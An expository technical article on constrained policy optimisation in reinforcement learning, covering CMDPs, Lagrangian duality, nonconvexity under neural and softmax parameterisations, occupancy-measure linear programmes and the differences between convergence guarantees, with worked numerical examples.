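# Constrained policy optimisation with nonlinear function approximation: nonconvexity and convergence guarantees

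## The problem and the kinds of guarantee

Constrained policy optimisation is a branch of reinforcement learning in which a program learns a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible while keeping an expected cost below a fixed limit. Typical applications are robots that must avoid obstacles, self-driving cars and communication networks that must keep a minimum level of service. In most current systems the rule is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. Neither the reward nor the cost is a convex function of those weights, so the classical theory of constrained optimisation, which relies on convexity, does not apply directly. Researchers have still proved many convergence results, but these differ widely in what they guarantee.

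### Decision processes and policy gradients

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step. At step t the agent is in a state s_t, picks an action a_t, receives a reward r(s_t, a_t) and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

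V_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ).

When there are too many states to list, a parameter vector θ, such as the weights of a network, determines the policy π_θ, and V_r(θ) is short for V_r(π_θ). Training then climbs the gradient of V_r(θ). Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put this policy gradient into a form that an agent can estimate from its own experience:

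∇V_r(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_r(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a|s) ].

The expectation is over the states that π_θ visits, weighted by discounted visit frequency, and the actions it takes there. The advantage A_r(s, a) is the expected gain from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, compared with following the policy from the start. A gradient step therefore makes better-than-average actions more likely. The exact advantage is unknown, so most methods train a second function, the critic, to estimate it. They alternate between improving the critic and updating the policy, and any error in the critic passes into the gradient.

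### Adding a limit on cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit b. The cost value V_c(θ) has the same definition as V_r(θ), with c in place of r, and its gradient has the same form. The problem is to

maximise V_r(θ) subject to V_c(θ) ≤ b.

Adding more costs, each with its own limit, changes the formulation little. Many papers instead require an expected utility to stay above a threshold, but negating the utility and the threshold gives the same problem.

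*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), for example, uses Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark suite in which a simulated robot earns reward for navigating and incurs a cost for each safety violation at each step. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the limit on its expected total cost is 25. That total is undiscounted, whereas most of the theory concerns discounted cost, and the two limits are not interchangeable. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted value of about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. If the robot incurred the whole cost near the end of the episode, the discounted value would be close to zero.

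The cost function is a design choice. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) starts the cost at a danger distance from an obstacle and ends the episode at a shorter collision distance, so the policy receives a warning signal before the robot hits anything.

A designer could drop the constraint and maximise V_r(θ) − w·V_c(θ) with a hand-chosen weight w. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) objects that no simple relation links w to the resulting policy's cost, so tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself. A limit in units of cost is usually easier to specify than a weight.

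Constraints also change what an optimal policy looks like. For example, if a single decision offers one action with reward 1 and cost 1 and another with reward 0 and cost 0, and expected cost is limited to 1/2, the best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, but Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that a CMDP may have none. The policy in the example also reaches the cost limit exactly, which is typical. For finitely many states and actions, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if every unconstrained optimum breaks the limit, then every constrained optimum has V_c = b exactly. A method that seeks the optimum is then heading for the edge of the permitted region, where a small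 error can violate the constraint.

### Convexity, multipliers and stationary points

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A function f is convex if f(tx + (1−t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1−t) f(y) for all points x and y in its convex domain and any t between 0 and 1, so that its graph never rises above a chord. It is concave if the inequality is reversed. When the objective is concave and the feasible set is convex, every local maximum is a global one. A CMDP has this structure when its variables are occupancy measures, the discounted frequencies of state-action pairs, because it is then a linear programme. It generally lacks this structure when its variables are the weights θ.

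The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(θ, λ) = V_r(θ) − λ (V_c(θ) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost above the limit. The minimum of L over λ is V_r(θ) for a policy within the limit, but L has no lower bound for a policy over the limit, because λ can grow indefinitely. Maximising this minimum over θ is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Primal-dual methods raise λ when the cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below, while updating the policy to increase L.

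Slater's condition requires some policy π̄ with room to spare:

V_c(π̄) ≤ b − ξ for some ξ > 0.

The number ξ, the Slater margin, measures how far inside the limit a policy can get, and it also controls the price. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, give a short argument for problems over all policies. Strong duality holds there, meaning that the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter, so at an optimal multiplier λ⋆ the largest value of L equals the constrained optimum V_r⋆. Putting π̄ into L gives at least V_r(π̄) + λ⋆ξ. Hence

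λ⋆ ≤ (V_r⋆ − V_r(π̄)) / ξ ≤ 1 / ((1−γ) ξ).

At γ = 0.99, shrinking the margin from 1 to 0.01 raises the cap on the multiplier from 100 to 10,000. Convergence bounds often contain this cap, so they become weaker as the limit approaches the lowest cost any policy can reach.

A stationary point, or KKT point after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, is a θ for which some λ satisfies

∇V_r(θ) = λ ∇V_c(θ), V_c(θ) ≤ b, λ ≥ 0, λ (V_c(θ) − b) = 0.

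Either the reward gradient is zero, or the policy's cost equals the limit and its reward gradient points in the same direction as its cost gradient, so any small step that increases reward to first order also increases cost. The last equation, complementary slackness, sets the Lagrange multiplier to zero when the cost is below the limit.

In a convex problem, Slater's condition ensures that an optimum is a KKT point. Nonconvex problems need a separate assumption, called a constraint qualification, as Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*. The usual one, the Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification, requires that each point on the boundary have a direction that reduces every binding cost to first order. With a single constraint, this means ∇V_c(θ) ≠ 0 wherever V_c(θ) = b. Whether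 this holds depends on the parameterisation as well as the task, and the existence of a very safe policy elsewhere does not guarantee it.

Algorithms reach KKT points only approximately, so a guarantee depends on how "approximately" is defined. *CSPO* (2026), which analyses a surrogate of the constrained problem, requires λ ≥ 0 and bounds three quantities by ε: the norm of the Lagrangian gradient, the violation, and the product of λ and the violation. That product uses the positive part of the violation, so it is zero for any feasible policy. A policy well inside the limit can therefore pass with a large λ, although it is stationary only for a penalised reward and could still increase its reward by using its slack. The exact KKT conditions rule out such a point.

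### Four distinctions between guarantees

**Stationary or global.** A KKT point of a nonconvex problem may be a poor local maximum, or no maximum at all. Mestres and colleagues target KKT points because the general problem is NP-hard. Some results guarantee slightly less. Fan and colleagues proved that any convergent run of their method ends at a stationary point of the boundary V_c = b, and that the KKT conditions hold if this point is also a local maximum over the feasible set. Otherwise, the reward and cost gradients could point in opposite directions, and the policy could gain reward by becoming safer. A global guarantee compares the policy with the best value V_r⋆ and needs more structure than smoothness. Such guarantees are possible for some nonconcave problems. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, policy gradients reach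 the global optimum of unconstrained problems with a separate parameter for every state-action pair.

**Asymptotic or with a rate.** An asymptotic theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many updates. A rate bounds the error after T updates, or equivalently the number of updates needed to reach an error ε. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, consider asymptotic results to be of little practical use, since convergence can be arbitrarily slow and the policy can exceed the constraint limit at any finite time. That seems right for anyone deciding when to stop training, but a rate can be almost as little use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, tabulate bounds for comparable problems that range from ln(1/ε) to 1/ε^10 gradient evaluations, some with constants that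 may be unbounded. At ε = 0.01, the slowest of these is of order 10^20. It also matters whether a rate is stated in updates or in samples. The primal-dual method of Ding, Zhang and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε² updates with exact gradients, but 1/ε⁴ sampled trajectories without them. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 updates or 100 million trajectories at ε = 0.01.

**Average-iterate or last-iterate.** Training produces a sequence of policies θ_1, …, θ_T. Many theorems for primal-dual methods bound only the averages

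(1/T) Σ_t (V_r⋆ − V_r(θ_t)) ≤ ε and (1/T) Σ_t (V_c(θ_t) − b) ≤ ε.

Suppose that V_r⋆ = 10 and that training alternates between two policies. Policy A earns a reward of 12 and has cost b + 1, so it violates the limit by 1. Policy B earns 8 and has cost b − 1, so it has a slack of 1. After any even number of steps, the average violation and the average loss of reward are both zero, and both bounds hold with ε = 0. But every second policy violates the limit, and whoever saves the last policy gets either A, with a violation of 1, or B, with a reward loss of 2.

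Efroni and colleagues call this cancellation of errors. The remedy is to count only the positive part of each violation. In the example, the average of max(0, V_c(θ_t) − b) is 1/2, and further training does not lower it. Efroni and colleagues could bound the positive parts for algorithms based on linear programming, but only the signed sums for algorithms based on the Lagrangian. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) trace this weakness beyond the proofs to real oscillation of the policies around the optimum, which they also observed in simulations.

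An average guarantee is still useful if a system draws one of the T stored policies at random for each episode, because the expected cost of the mixture then equals the average cost, which is exactly b in the example. Lu and colleagues point out that the system must store every intermediate policy and that the limit holds only in expectation over the draw. Averaging the weights of A and B does not guarantee the same cost, because cost is not linear in θ. A last-iterate guarantee bounds V_r⋆ − V_r(θ_T) and the constraint violation of θ_T, the network that practitioners normally deploy.

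A guarantee can cover only the final policy or every policy used during training. Training may go through thousands of bad policies before it reaches a good one, which hardly matters in a simulator, but on a physical robot each bad policy can cause a crash. The stricter requirement is V_c(θ_t) ≤ b for every t, which Mestres and colleagues call an anytime guarantee. Their guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, because the agent estimates its costs from finitely many episodes. The stricter requirement also calls for prior knowledge. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes an initial policy that meets the limit with a margin under every model of the environment still considered possible, and remarks that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the environment.

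A guarantee that is strong in one of these respects implies little about the others. The method of Mestres and colleagues satisfies the constraint during training but aims only at KKT points. Ding, Zhang and colleagues prove global optimality with a convergence rate, but only for averages over the iterations.

### What a limit on expected cost leaves open

All four distinctions concern V_c, which is an average over episodes, so a policy that meets V_c(θ) ≤ b at every step of training can still have individual trajectories with costs far above the limit. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with cost 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and cost 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times that limit.

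They measured the same pattern in trained networks. On the navigation task PointGoal1, policies trained with the CPO algorithm had a mean cost of 19 over three training runs, below the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. The four other algorithms they tested on that task exceeded the limit, with mean costs between 47 and 55.

An optimal policy can have this defect too. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which the action "left" brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and "right" ends the episode. If expected damage is limited to 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and 10 in about 13 per cent. A policy that goes left exactly five times and then right earns the same expected reward and never exceeds the limit, but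 it has to keep count of the damage so far.

With a suitable cost, a limit on expected cumulative cost also limits the probability of leaving a safe set. Let c be 1 whenever the state lies outside the safe set and 0 otherwise. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so is the probability of at least one unsafe step. Mestres and colleagues use a discounted version of this argument over a horizon of T steps, for which the limit on discounted cost has to be about γ^T δ. This limit can be very conservative. With γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the permitted discounted cost is about 0.000004. The converse does not hold, since a limit on the probability does not imply the same limit on expected cost, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the cumulative and the probabilistic constraint as different problems.

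## How policy parameters make the objective and the constraint nonconvex

For a CMDP with finitely many states, standard software can find a global optimum of the linear programme over occupancy measures. The same problem is generally nonconvex in the policy's action probabilities, even when no neural network produces them.

### The linear programme over occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy π is the table of discounted frequencies

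d(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

A visit at step t counts γ^t times as much as a visit at the start, and the factor 1−γ makes the entries sum to one. Both values are linear in the table:

(1−γ) V_r(π) = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) r(s, a) and (1−γ) V_c(π) = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) c(s, a).

Not every table of probabilities is an occupancy measure. An agent can be in state s only if it started there or moved there, so the frequencies must satisfy a flow equation for each state:

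Σ_a d(s, a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} d(s', a') P(s | s', a').

Here μ is the distribution of the starting state and P(s | s', a') is the probability of moving from s' to s after action a'. Conversely, every nonnegative solution of these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, namely

π(a|s) = d(s, a) / Σ_{a'} d(s, a'),

with any choice of action in states of frequency zero. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof. For this π, the flow equations become a linear system in the state frequencies alone. Because γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution, so the frequencies of π must agree with those in d. The argument also covers policies that remember the whole history. Their frequencies satisfy the same equations, so some policy that looks only at the current state has the same expected reward and cost.

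The constrained problem is therefore to

maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) subject to Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1−γ) b, the flow equations and d ≥ 0.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) credits this equivalence to Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. Every linear programme has a dual, and *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes it out for this one. In the present notation, the dual is to minimise Σ_s μ(s) W(s) + λb over λ ≥ 0 and one number W(s) per state, subject to

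W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) W(s') for every s and a.

For a fixed λ, the smallest such W(s) is the best value obtainable from state s when each unit of cost reduces the reward by λ. The dual variable λ is therefore the Lagrange multiplier.

Borkar (1988), in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, described the set of occupancy measures for countably many states, under a mild assumption about which states the agent can reach. The set is convex and compact, and its extreme points (corners) come from deterministic policies. With finitely many states and actions, it is a polytope. A limit on cost removes part of this polytope and can create new corners that don't correspond to any deterministic policy, which is why a CMDP may need a randomised one. The approach extends a linear programme for finite problems that Borkar traces to Manne in *Convex Analytic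 Methods in Markov Decision Processes*.

The reformulation has practical limits. It needs one variable per state-action pair, and ten sensors with ten levels each already give 10^10 states. The flow equations contain the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not know. They also contain the starting distribution, which can affect the optimal policy. In an example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* with γ = 0, an agent that starts on the left with probability β > 1/2 should stay there with probability (2β−1)/β. The optimal policy for β = 0.6 stays with probability 1/3, and it violates the constraint if β rises to 0.75. Reward and cost must also share a discount factor. The same post cites a 2000 theorem by Feinberg that even checking feasibility is NP-hard for m states and 2m−1 constraints with different discount factors.

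### A two-state process

The problem is nonconvex in the policy even when the policy is a table of probabilities. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers only finite problems, describes the search over policies as nonconvex, and introduces occupancy measures to make it convex. *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) states that the linear programme is feasible only in the tabular setting and that, with function approximation, the objective and constraint are nonconvex in the policy parameter. Both statements are correct, but neither implies that the tabular problem is convex in the policy.

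Nonconvexity can arise in a process with only two decisions. The agent starts in state A, where "go" leads to state B and "stop" ends the episode. In B, both actions end the episode, but "go" has a cost of 1 and "stop" has none. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities of "go" in A and B. Without discounting, the expected cost is p1·p2, and the constraint requires it to be at most 0.2.

The policies (p1, p2) = (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both have cost 0.1, so both are feasible. Their midpoint (0.55, 0.55) has cost 0.3025, so it is infeasible. The feasible set is therefore nonconvex in the action probabilities, even though there is no network and each state has its own parameter.

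We can also describe each policy by its frequency of "go" in A, which is p1, and in B, which is p1·p2. The two policies are then the points (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), and their average is (0.55, 0.1). This average has cost 0.1 and belongs to the policy with p1 = 0.55 and p2 = 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. An agent that tossed a fair coin before each episode to choose between the two original policies would have the same frequencies. The first policy reaches B ten times as often as the second, so its low probability of "go" there gets ten times the weight, whereas a plain average of the probabilities weights them equally.

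The points for all policies together fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the cost limit is a horizontal line across it.

Ding and colleagues state as a lemma that there is a CMDP whose objective is not concave and whose feasible set is not convex in the policy parameters. Their example has the same structure. In the notation above, the agent earns a reward of 1 if it goes in A and stops in B, so V_r = p1(1−p2), and its constraint is equivalent to p1·p2 ≤ 0.1. They use a softmax policy, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter, and compare the parameter vectors θ and −θ. The midpoint is the zero vector, which gives every action probability 1/2.

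The counterexample for the constraint uses two values of θ that give the policies (10/11, 1/11) and (1/11, 10/11). Each policy has a cost of about 0.083, but the policy at the midpoint of the two θ values has a cost of 0.25, so the cost is not convex in θ. The counterexample for the objective uses the policies (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), which earn rewards of 9/16 and 1/16. The midpoint earns only 4/16, less than their average of 5/16, so the reward is not concave in θ.

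The nonconvexity does not depend on the softmax. In both pairs, averaging the probabilities directly also gives (1/2, 1/2), so the problem is also nonconvex for a policy that stores its probabilities in a table. However, the lemma proves only that nonconvex examples exist. Some CMDPs are easier, such as those where every episode consists of one decision in one state, which makes reward and cost linear in the action probabilities.

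The cause is the product of probabilities over time. Paternain and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory up to step t as

μ(s_0) π(a_0|s_0) · P(s_1|s_0, a_0) π(a_1|s_1) · … · P(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) π(a_t|s_t),

so each further decision multiplies in another action probability. If no episode visits a state twice, V_c is linear in the probabilities of any single state while the others stay fixed. It is not linear in all of them together, just as p1·p2 is linear in p1 and in p2 but has a saddle shape as a function of both.

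Return visits can make expected reward nonlinear in the action probabilities, even with a single state. Suppose an agent goes left with probability p, which earns one unit of reward and returns it to the same state, and otherwise goes right, which ends the episode. Without discounting, its expected reward is p/(1−p). This is 0 at p = 0 and 9 at p = 0.9, but about 0.8 at p = 0.45, where a linear function would give 4.5.

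### From weights to probabilities

The map from weights to policy can also add nonconvexity. A single decision among three actions isolates this effect because it involves no product over time. Suppose the first action has cost 1, the others have cost 0, and the expected cost must be at most 0.5. This constraint is linear in the action probabilities.

Under a softmax with parameters (log 10, log 10, −log 10), the probabilities are proportional to 10, 10 and 0.1, and the expected cost is just below 0.5. Swapping the last two parameters leaves the cost unchanged. The midpoint of the two parameter vectors is (log 10, 0, 0), which makes the probabilities proportional to 10, 1 and 1 and raises the expected cost to 0.83. Averaging the parameters takes geometric means of the unnormalised probabilities, which here shifts most of the probability to the costly action.

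Continuous actions can also make the constraint nonconvex. Yu and colleagues describe the usual Gaussian policy, which draws an action from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of state features and whose standard deviation is the exponential of another linear function. Suppose a robot using this policy must steer past an obstacle and crashes if its action lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it crashes in about 0.6 per cent of attempts if the mean is −1 or 1, but in about 99 per cent if the mean is 0, halfway between these two safe settings.

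### Shared weights and the loss of the linear programme

With a complete tabular policy, we can avoid these difficulties by optimising over occupancy measures instead. This may not work for a restricted policy class, because some occupancy measures in the polytope do not correspond to any policy in the class.

Suppose the two-state process uses a single parameter for both decisions, so p1 = p2 = p. A network could impose this if its features did not distinguish A from B. The attainable frequencies are then (p, p²), a curve inside the triangle. The average of its endpoints (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). No p attains this point, since p = 0.5 gives a second coordinate of 0.25. A coin toss between "always go" and "always stop" would attain it, but that mixture is not in the policy class.

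The tied problem is easy to solve. The limit p² ≤ 0.2 allows every p up to about 0.45, so the feasible set is a convex interval, although the set of attainable frequencies is nonconvex. The untied problem has a nonconvex feasible set in (p1, p2) but a convex set of attainable frequencies. Either kind of nonconvexity can therefore occur without the other. When the feasible set is nonconvex in the parameters, a local search may stop at a poor solution. When the set of attainable frequencies is nonconvex, there can be a duality gap even if the search over parameters is trivial.

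The nonconvexity can be written algebraically in a closely related problem, where an agent without memory cannot tell certain states apart. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) shows that maximising the agent's reward still means maximising a linear function of the frequencies, but under polynomial constraints. A linear condition on the policy, such as p1 = p2, becomes a polynomial condition on the frequencies because each probability is a ratio of two frequencies. In the two-state process, the condition is that the second coordinate equals the square of the first. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) derives explicit polynomial inequalities of this kind under a mild assumption. For a deep network, the attainable set generally has no comparably simple description.

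Restricting the policies can also make a problem much harder to solve. Some designers want deterministic policies, for example because a randomised decision is difficult to justify to a customer. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof uses a directed graph with N vertices, where vertices are states, edges are actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves vertex s_0. A deterministic policy that starts at s_0 has value 1/(1−γ^N) only if it first returns there after exactly N steps, which means it visits every vertex once. Finding such a policy solves the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete. If the agent may randomise, the question becomes whether a set of linear constraints has a solution, and polynomial-time algorithms can answer it when the constraints are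 well conditioned.

The theorem does not apply directly to networks with random outputs, but it shows that a tractable CMDP can become intractable when the designer restricts the policies.

### Estimating the constraint

The examples so far assume that the expected cost is known exactly. In practice V_c(θ) is an expectation without a closed form, as Yu and colleagues note, so the agent must estimate it from sampled trajectories. Ding and colleagues end each episode with probability 1−γ at every step and add up the undiscounted costs. This estimate is unbiased because the expected total equals the discounted value.

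An unbiased estimate can still be far off. Suppose a policy in the two-state process has a true cost of 0.19, just below the limit of 0.2. After 100 episodes, the standard error is about 0.04, and the estimate exceeds the limit in roughly a third of such trials. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes about 150,000 episodes. This difficulty would remain if the problem were convex, and it is worst near the boundary, where constrained optima usually lie.

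### How the common policy classes compare

The policy classes differ in the frequencies they can attain and in how well they fit the assumptions of convergence proofs. Ding and colleagues repeatedly use two such assumptions. Smoothness requires that the gradient of log π_θ(a|s) change by at most a constant β times the change in θ. Fisher non-degeneracy requires that the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix stay above a positive constant for every θ. This matrix is the average of ∇log π_θ(a|s) times its transpose, and it measures how strongly each direction in parameter space changes the policy.

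| Policy class | How it sets action probabilities | Policies it can represent | Fit with the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One probability per state-action pair | All | Updates must project back onto valid probabilities |
| Tabular softmax | Exponential of one parameter per pair, normalised | All with positive probabilities; deterministic ones only in the limit | Smooth, but the Fisher matrix is singular |
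| Log-linear | Exponential of a linear function of features, normalised | Those whose log-probability ratios are linear in the features | Smooth if the features are bounded |
| Gaussian | Normal density with state-dependent mean and spread | One bell curve per state | Ding and colleagues list it as Fisher non-degenerate |
| Neural softmax | Exponential of a network's output, normalised | Almost all, if the network is large enough | Depends on the architecture and the size of the weights |

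The tabular softmax keeps the set of attainable frequencies convex, but it approaches a deterministic policy only as parameters go to infinity. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that gradients can therefore become vanishingly small near suboptimal policies that are almost deterministic. The Fisher matrix is also singular, because adding the same number to all parameters of one state leaves the policy unchanged.

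A log-linear policy with one indicator feature per state-action pair is the tabular softmax. With a single feature that equals 1 for "go" in both A and B and 0 for "stop", it produces exactly the tied policies of the two-state process. Most uses have more than one feature but far fewer than one per state-action pair, so the class may exclude the optimal policy.

For Gaussian policies, ∇log π_θ(a|s) grows without bound as the action moves away from the mean, so theorems that assume this gradient is bounded need some restriction on the actions. Gaussian policies also cannot represent passing an obstacle on the left or right with equal probability, because that distribution has two peaks.

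Ding and colleagues include neural networks in their class of smooth policies, but deep networks have difficulty satisfying the assumptions. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, make the policy non-differentiable at some weights. Even with smooth units, the curvature with respect to one layer's weights can grow with the weights of the next layer, so a single β usually holds only if the weights are bounded. Ding and colleagues note that Fisher non-degeneracy holds for some neural policies, but on a finite problem it fails for any network with more weights than |S|(|A|−1), the number of free action probabilities. In such a network, the weights can always be changed in some direction that leaves every action probability the same to first order.

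Large networks do have the advantage of being more expressive. Paternain and colleagues call a parameterisation ε-universal if it can approximate every policy with absolute errors in the action probabilities that sum to at most ε in each state. They prove that the corresponding errors in the occupancy measure sum to at most ε/(1−γ). The average of two attainable occupancy measures is therefore within this distance of a third attainable one, so the attainable set is nearly convex when ε is small enough. For long horizons, ε must be very small. At γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which is half the largest possible distance, and a bound of 0.01 requires ε = 0.0001. The result also concerns only the existence of suitable weights, and training must still solve a nonconvex problem to find them.

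## Strong duality and the gap caused by restricted policies

### The dual function

One way around a nonconvex problem in θ is to optimise over the multiplier instead. The dual function is the largest value of the Lagrangian for a given λ:

D(λ) = max_θ [ V_r(θ) − λ (V_c(θ) − b) ].

Apart from the constant λb, the expression in brackets is the value of π_θ under the reward r − λc, so computing D(λ) is an unconstrained reinforcement learning problem. The dual problem is to minimise D(λ) over λ ≥ 0, and D⋆ denotes the minimum.

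The dual function D is convex for any policy class, whether it contains tabular policies, deep networks or only three policies. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with value V_r at λ = 0 and slope b − V_c. D is the pointwise supremum of these lines over the policy class, so it is convex. The dual problem has only one variable per constraint, regardless of how many weights the network has.

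The dual value D⋆ can exceed the best feasible reward, and the difference is the duality gap. If a policy is within the limit, its line has a nonnegative slope and so never falls below the policy's reward. D(λ) is therefore at least the best feasible reward for every λ ≥ 0.

The two-state process shows both possibilities once its reward and cost are changed. Suppose "go" in B earns a reward of 1, "go" in A has a cost of 1, and b = 0.5. Then V_r = p1·p2 and V_c = p1. If p1 and p2 can be chosen freely, the best feasible policy has p1 = 0.5 and p2 = 1, and its reward is 0.5. Setting p2 = 1 also maximises the Lagrangian, which leaves p1(1−λ) + 0.5λ. Hence D(λ) = 1 − 0.5λ for λ up to 1 and D(λ) = 0.5λ for larger λ. The minimum of D is 0.5, at λ = 1, which equals the best feasible reward, so there is no gap.

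If the probabilities are tied so that p1 = p2 = p, the reward is p² and the cost is p. The best feasible policy is then p = 0.5, with a reward of 0.25. The Lagrangian, p² − λp + 0.5λ, is convex in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1, where it equals 0.5λ and 1 − 0.5λ respectively. The dual function is therefore the same as before, and D⋆ is still 0.5. The gap is 0.25, which equals the best feasible reward.

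### Why the gap is zero over all policies

Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap over all policies is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, even though the problem is nonconvex in the action probabilities. They did this by studying how the optimum changes with the limit b. Let v(u), called the perturbation function, be the best reward over all policies when the limit is b + u instead of b, so that v(0) = V_r⋆.

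The main step is to show that v is concave. Suppose the limits b + u1 and b + u2 have optimal policies π1 and π2 with occupancy measures d1 and d2. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so the mixture μ·d1 + (1−μ)·d2 is the occupancy measure of some policy. By linearity, this policy's reward is the weighted average of the two optimal rewards, and its cost is at most b + μ·u1 + (1−μ)·u2. The best reward under that limit is at least this average, so v never lies below its chords.

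The rest is a standard theorem of convex analysis, the Fenchel-Moreau theorem, and a tangent line gives the idea. A concave function lies below its tangents. If λ⋆ is the slope of a tangent at u = 0, then v(u) ≤ V_r⋆ + λ⋆u for every u. Any policy π is feasible for the limit V_c(π), which corresponds to u = V_c(π) − b, so

V_r(π) ≤ V_r⋆ + λ⋆ (V_c(π) − b).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ⋆) ≤ V_r⋆ for every policy, so D(λ⋆) ≤ V_r⋆. Since D is never below V_r⋆, the two are equal. Slater's condition keeps the problem feasible for slightly tighter limits, so zero is in the interior of the range where v is finite and the tangent cannot be vertical. With finitely many states and actions, linear programming duality gives a zero gap even without Slater's condition, if the problem is feasible.

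The slope λ⋆ is the reward gained per unit of extra cost allowed, for small changes in the limit. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) illustrates this with a navigation experiment in which the agent had to avoid several obstacles, each with its own constraint and multiplier. The multipliers ranged from about 1.1 to 2.8. The experimenters removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the policy. Reward rose most when they removed the obstacle with the largest multiplier and least when they removed the one with the smallest.

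Ding and colleagues use the same tangent to turn a bound on reward into a bound on violation. Suppose a policy's loss of reward plus C times its violation is at most κ, where C ≥ 2λ⋆. By the inequality above, exceeding the limit by x can raise the reward by at most λ⋆x. So (C − λ⋆)x ≤ κ, and the violation is at most 2κ/C. If C is below λ⋆, this bound does not hold, because the extra reward can offset the penalty for the violation.

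The proof fails for the tied policies at the step that produces an intermediate policy, because no tied policy has the average of the occupancy measures for p = 0 and p = 1. The best reward of a tied policy under a limit x between 0 and 1 is x², which is convex in x. The dual problem in effect replaces this curve with the lowest concave function above it, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At x = 0.5, the line is at 0.5 and the curve at 0.25, a gap of 0.25. The gap falls to 0.09 at x = 0.9 and to zero at x = 1, so it depends on the limit as well as on the policy class.

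Even with a rich policy class, there can be a duality gap if the values are not linear in a single occupancy measure. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the agent must plan for the worst transition probability in a given range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single number. The worst case can differ between policies, so averaging two occupancy measures no longer averages the two values.

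### The bound for nearly universal classes

For networks, the question is how large the gap can be when the class is ε-universal, so that it approximates every policy to within ε in each state. Let B_r and B_c be bounds on the absolute values of the reward and the cost. For one constraint, the theorem of Paternain and colleagues says

V_r⋆ ≥ D_θ⋆ ≥ V_r⋆ − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) · ε/(1−γ).

V_r⋆ is the optimum over all policies, and D_θ⋆ is the dual value for the restricted class. λ_ε is an optimal multiplier for the problem over all policies with the limit tightened slightly to b − B_c·ε/(1−γ). With several constraints, the sum of the multipliers replaces λ_ε, and B_c is the largest cost bound.

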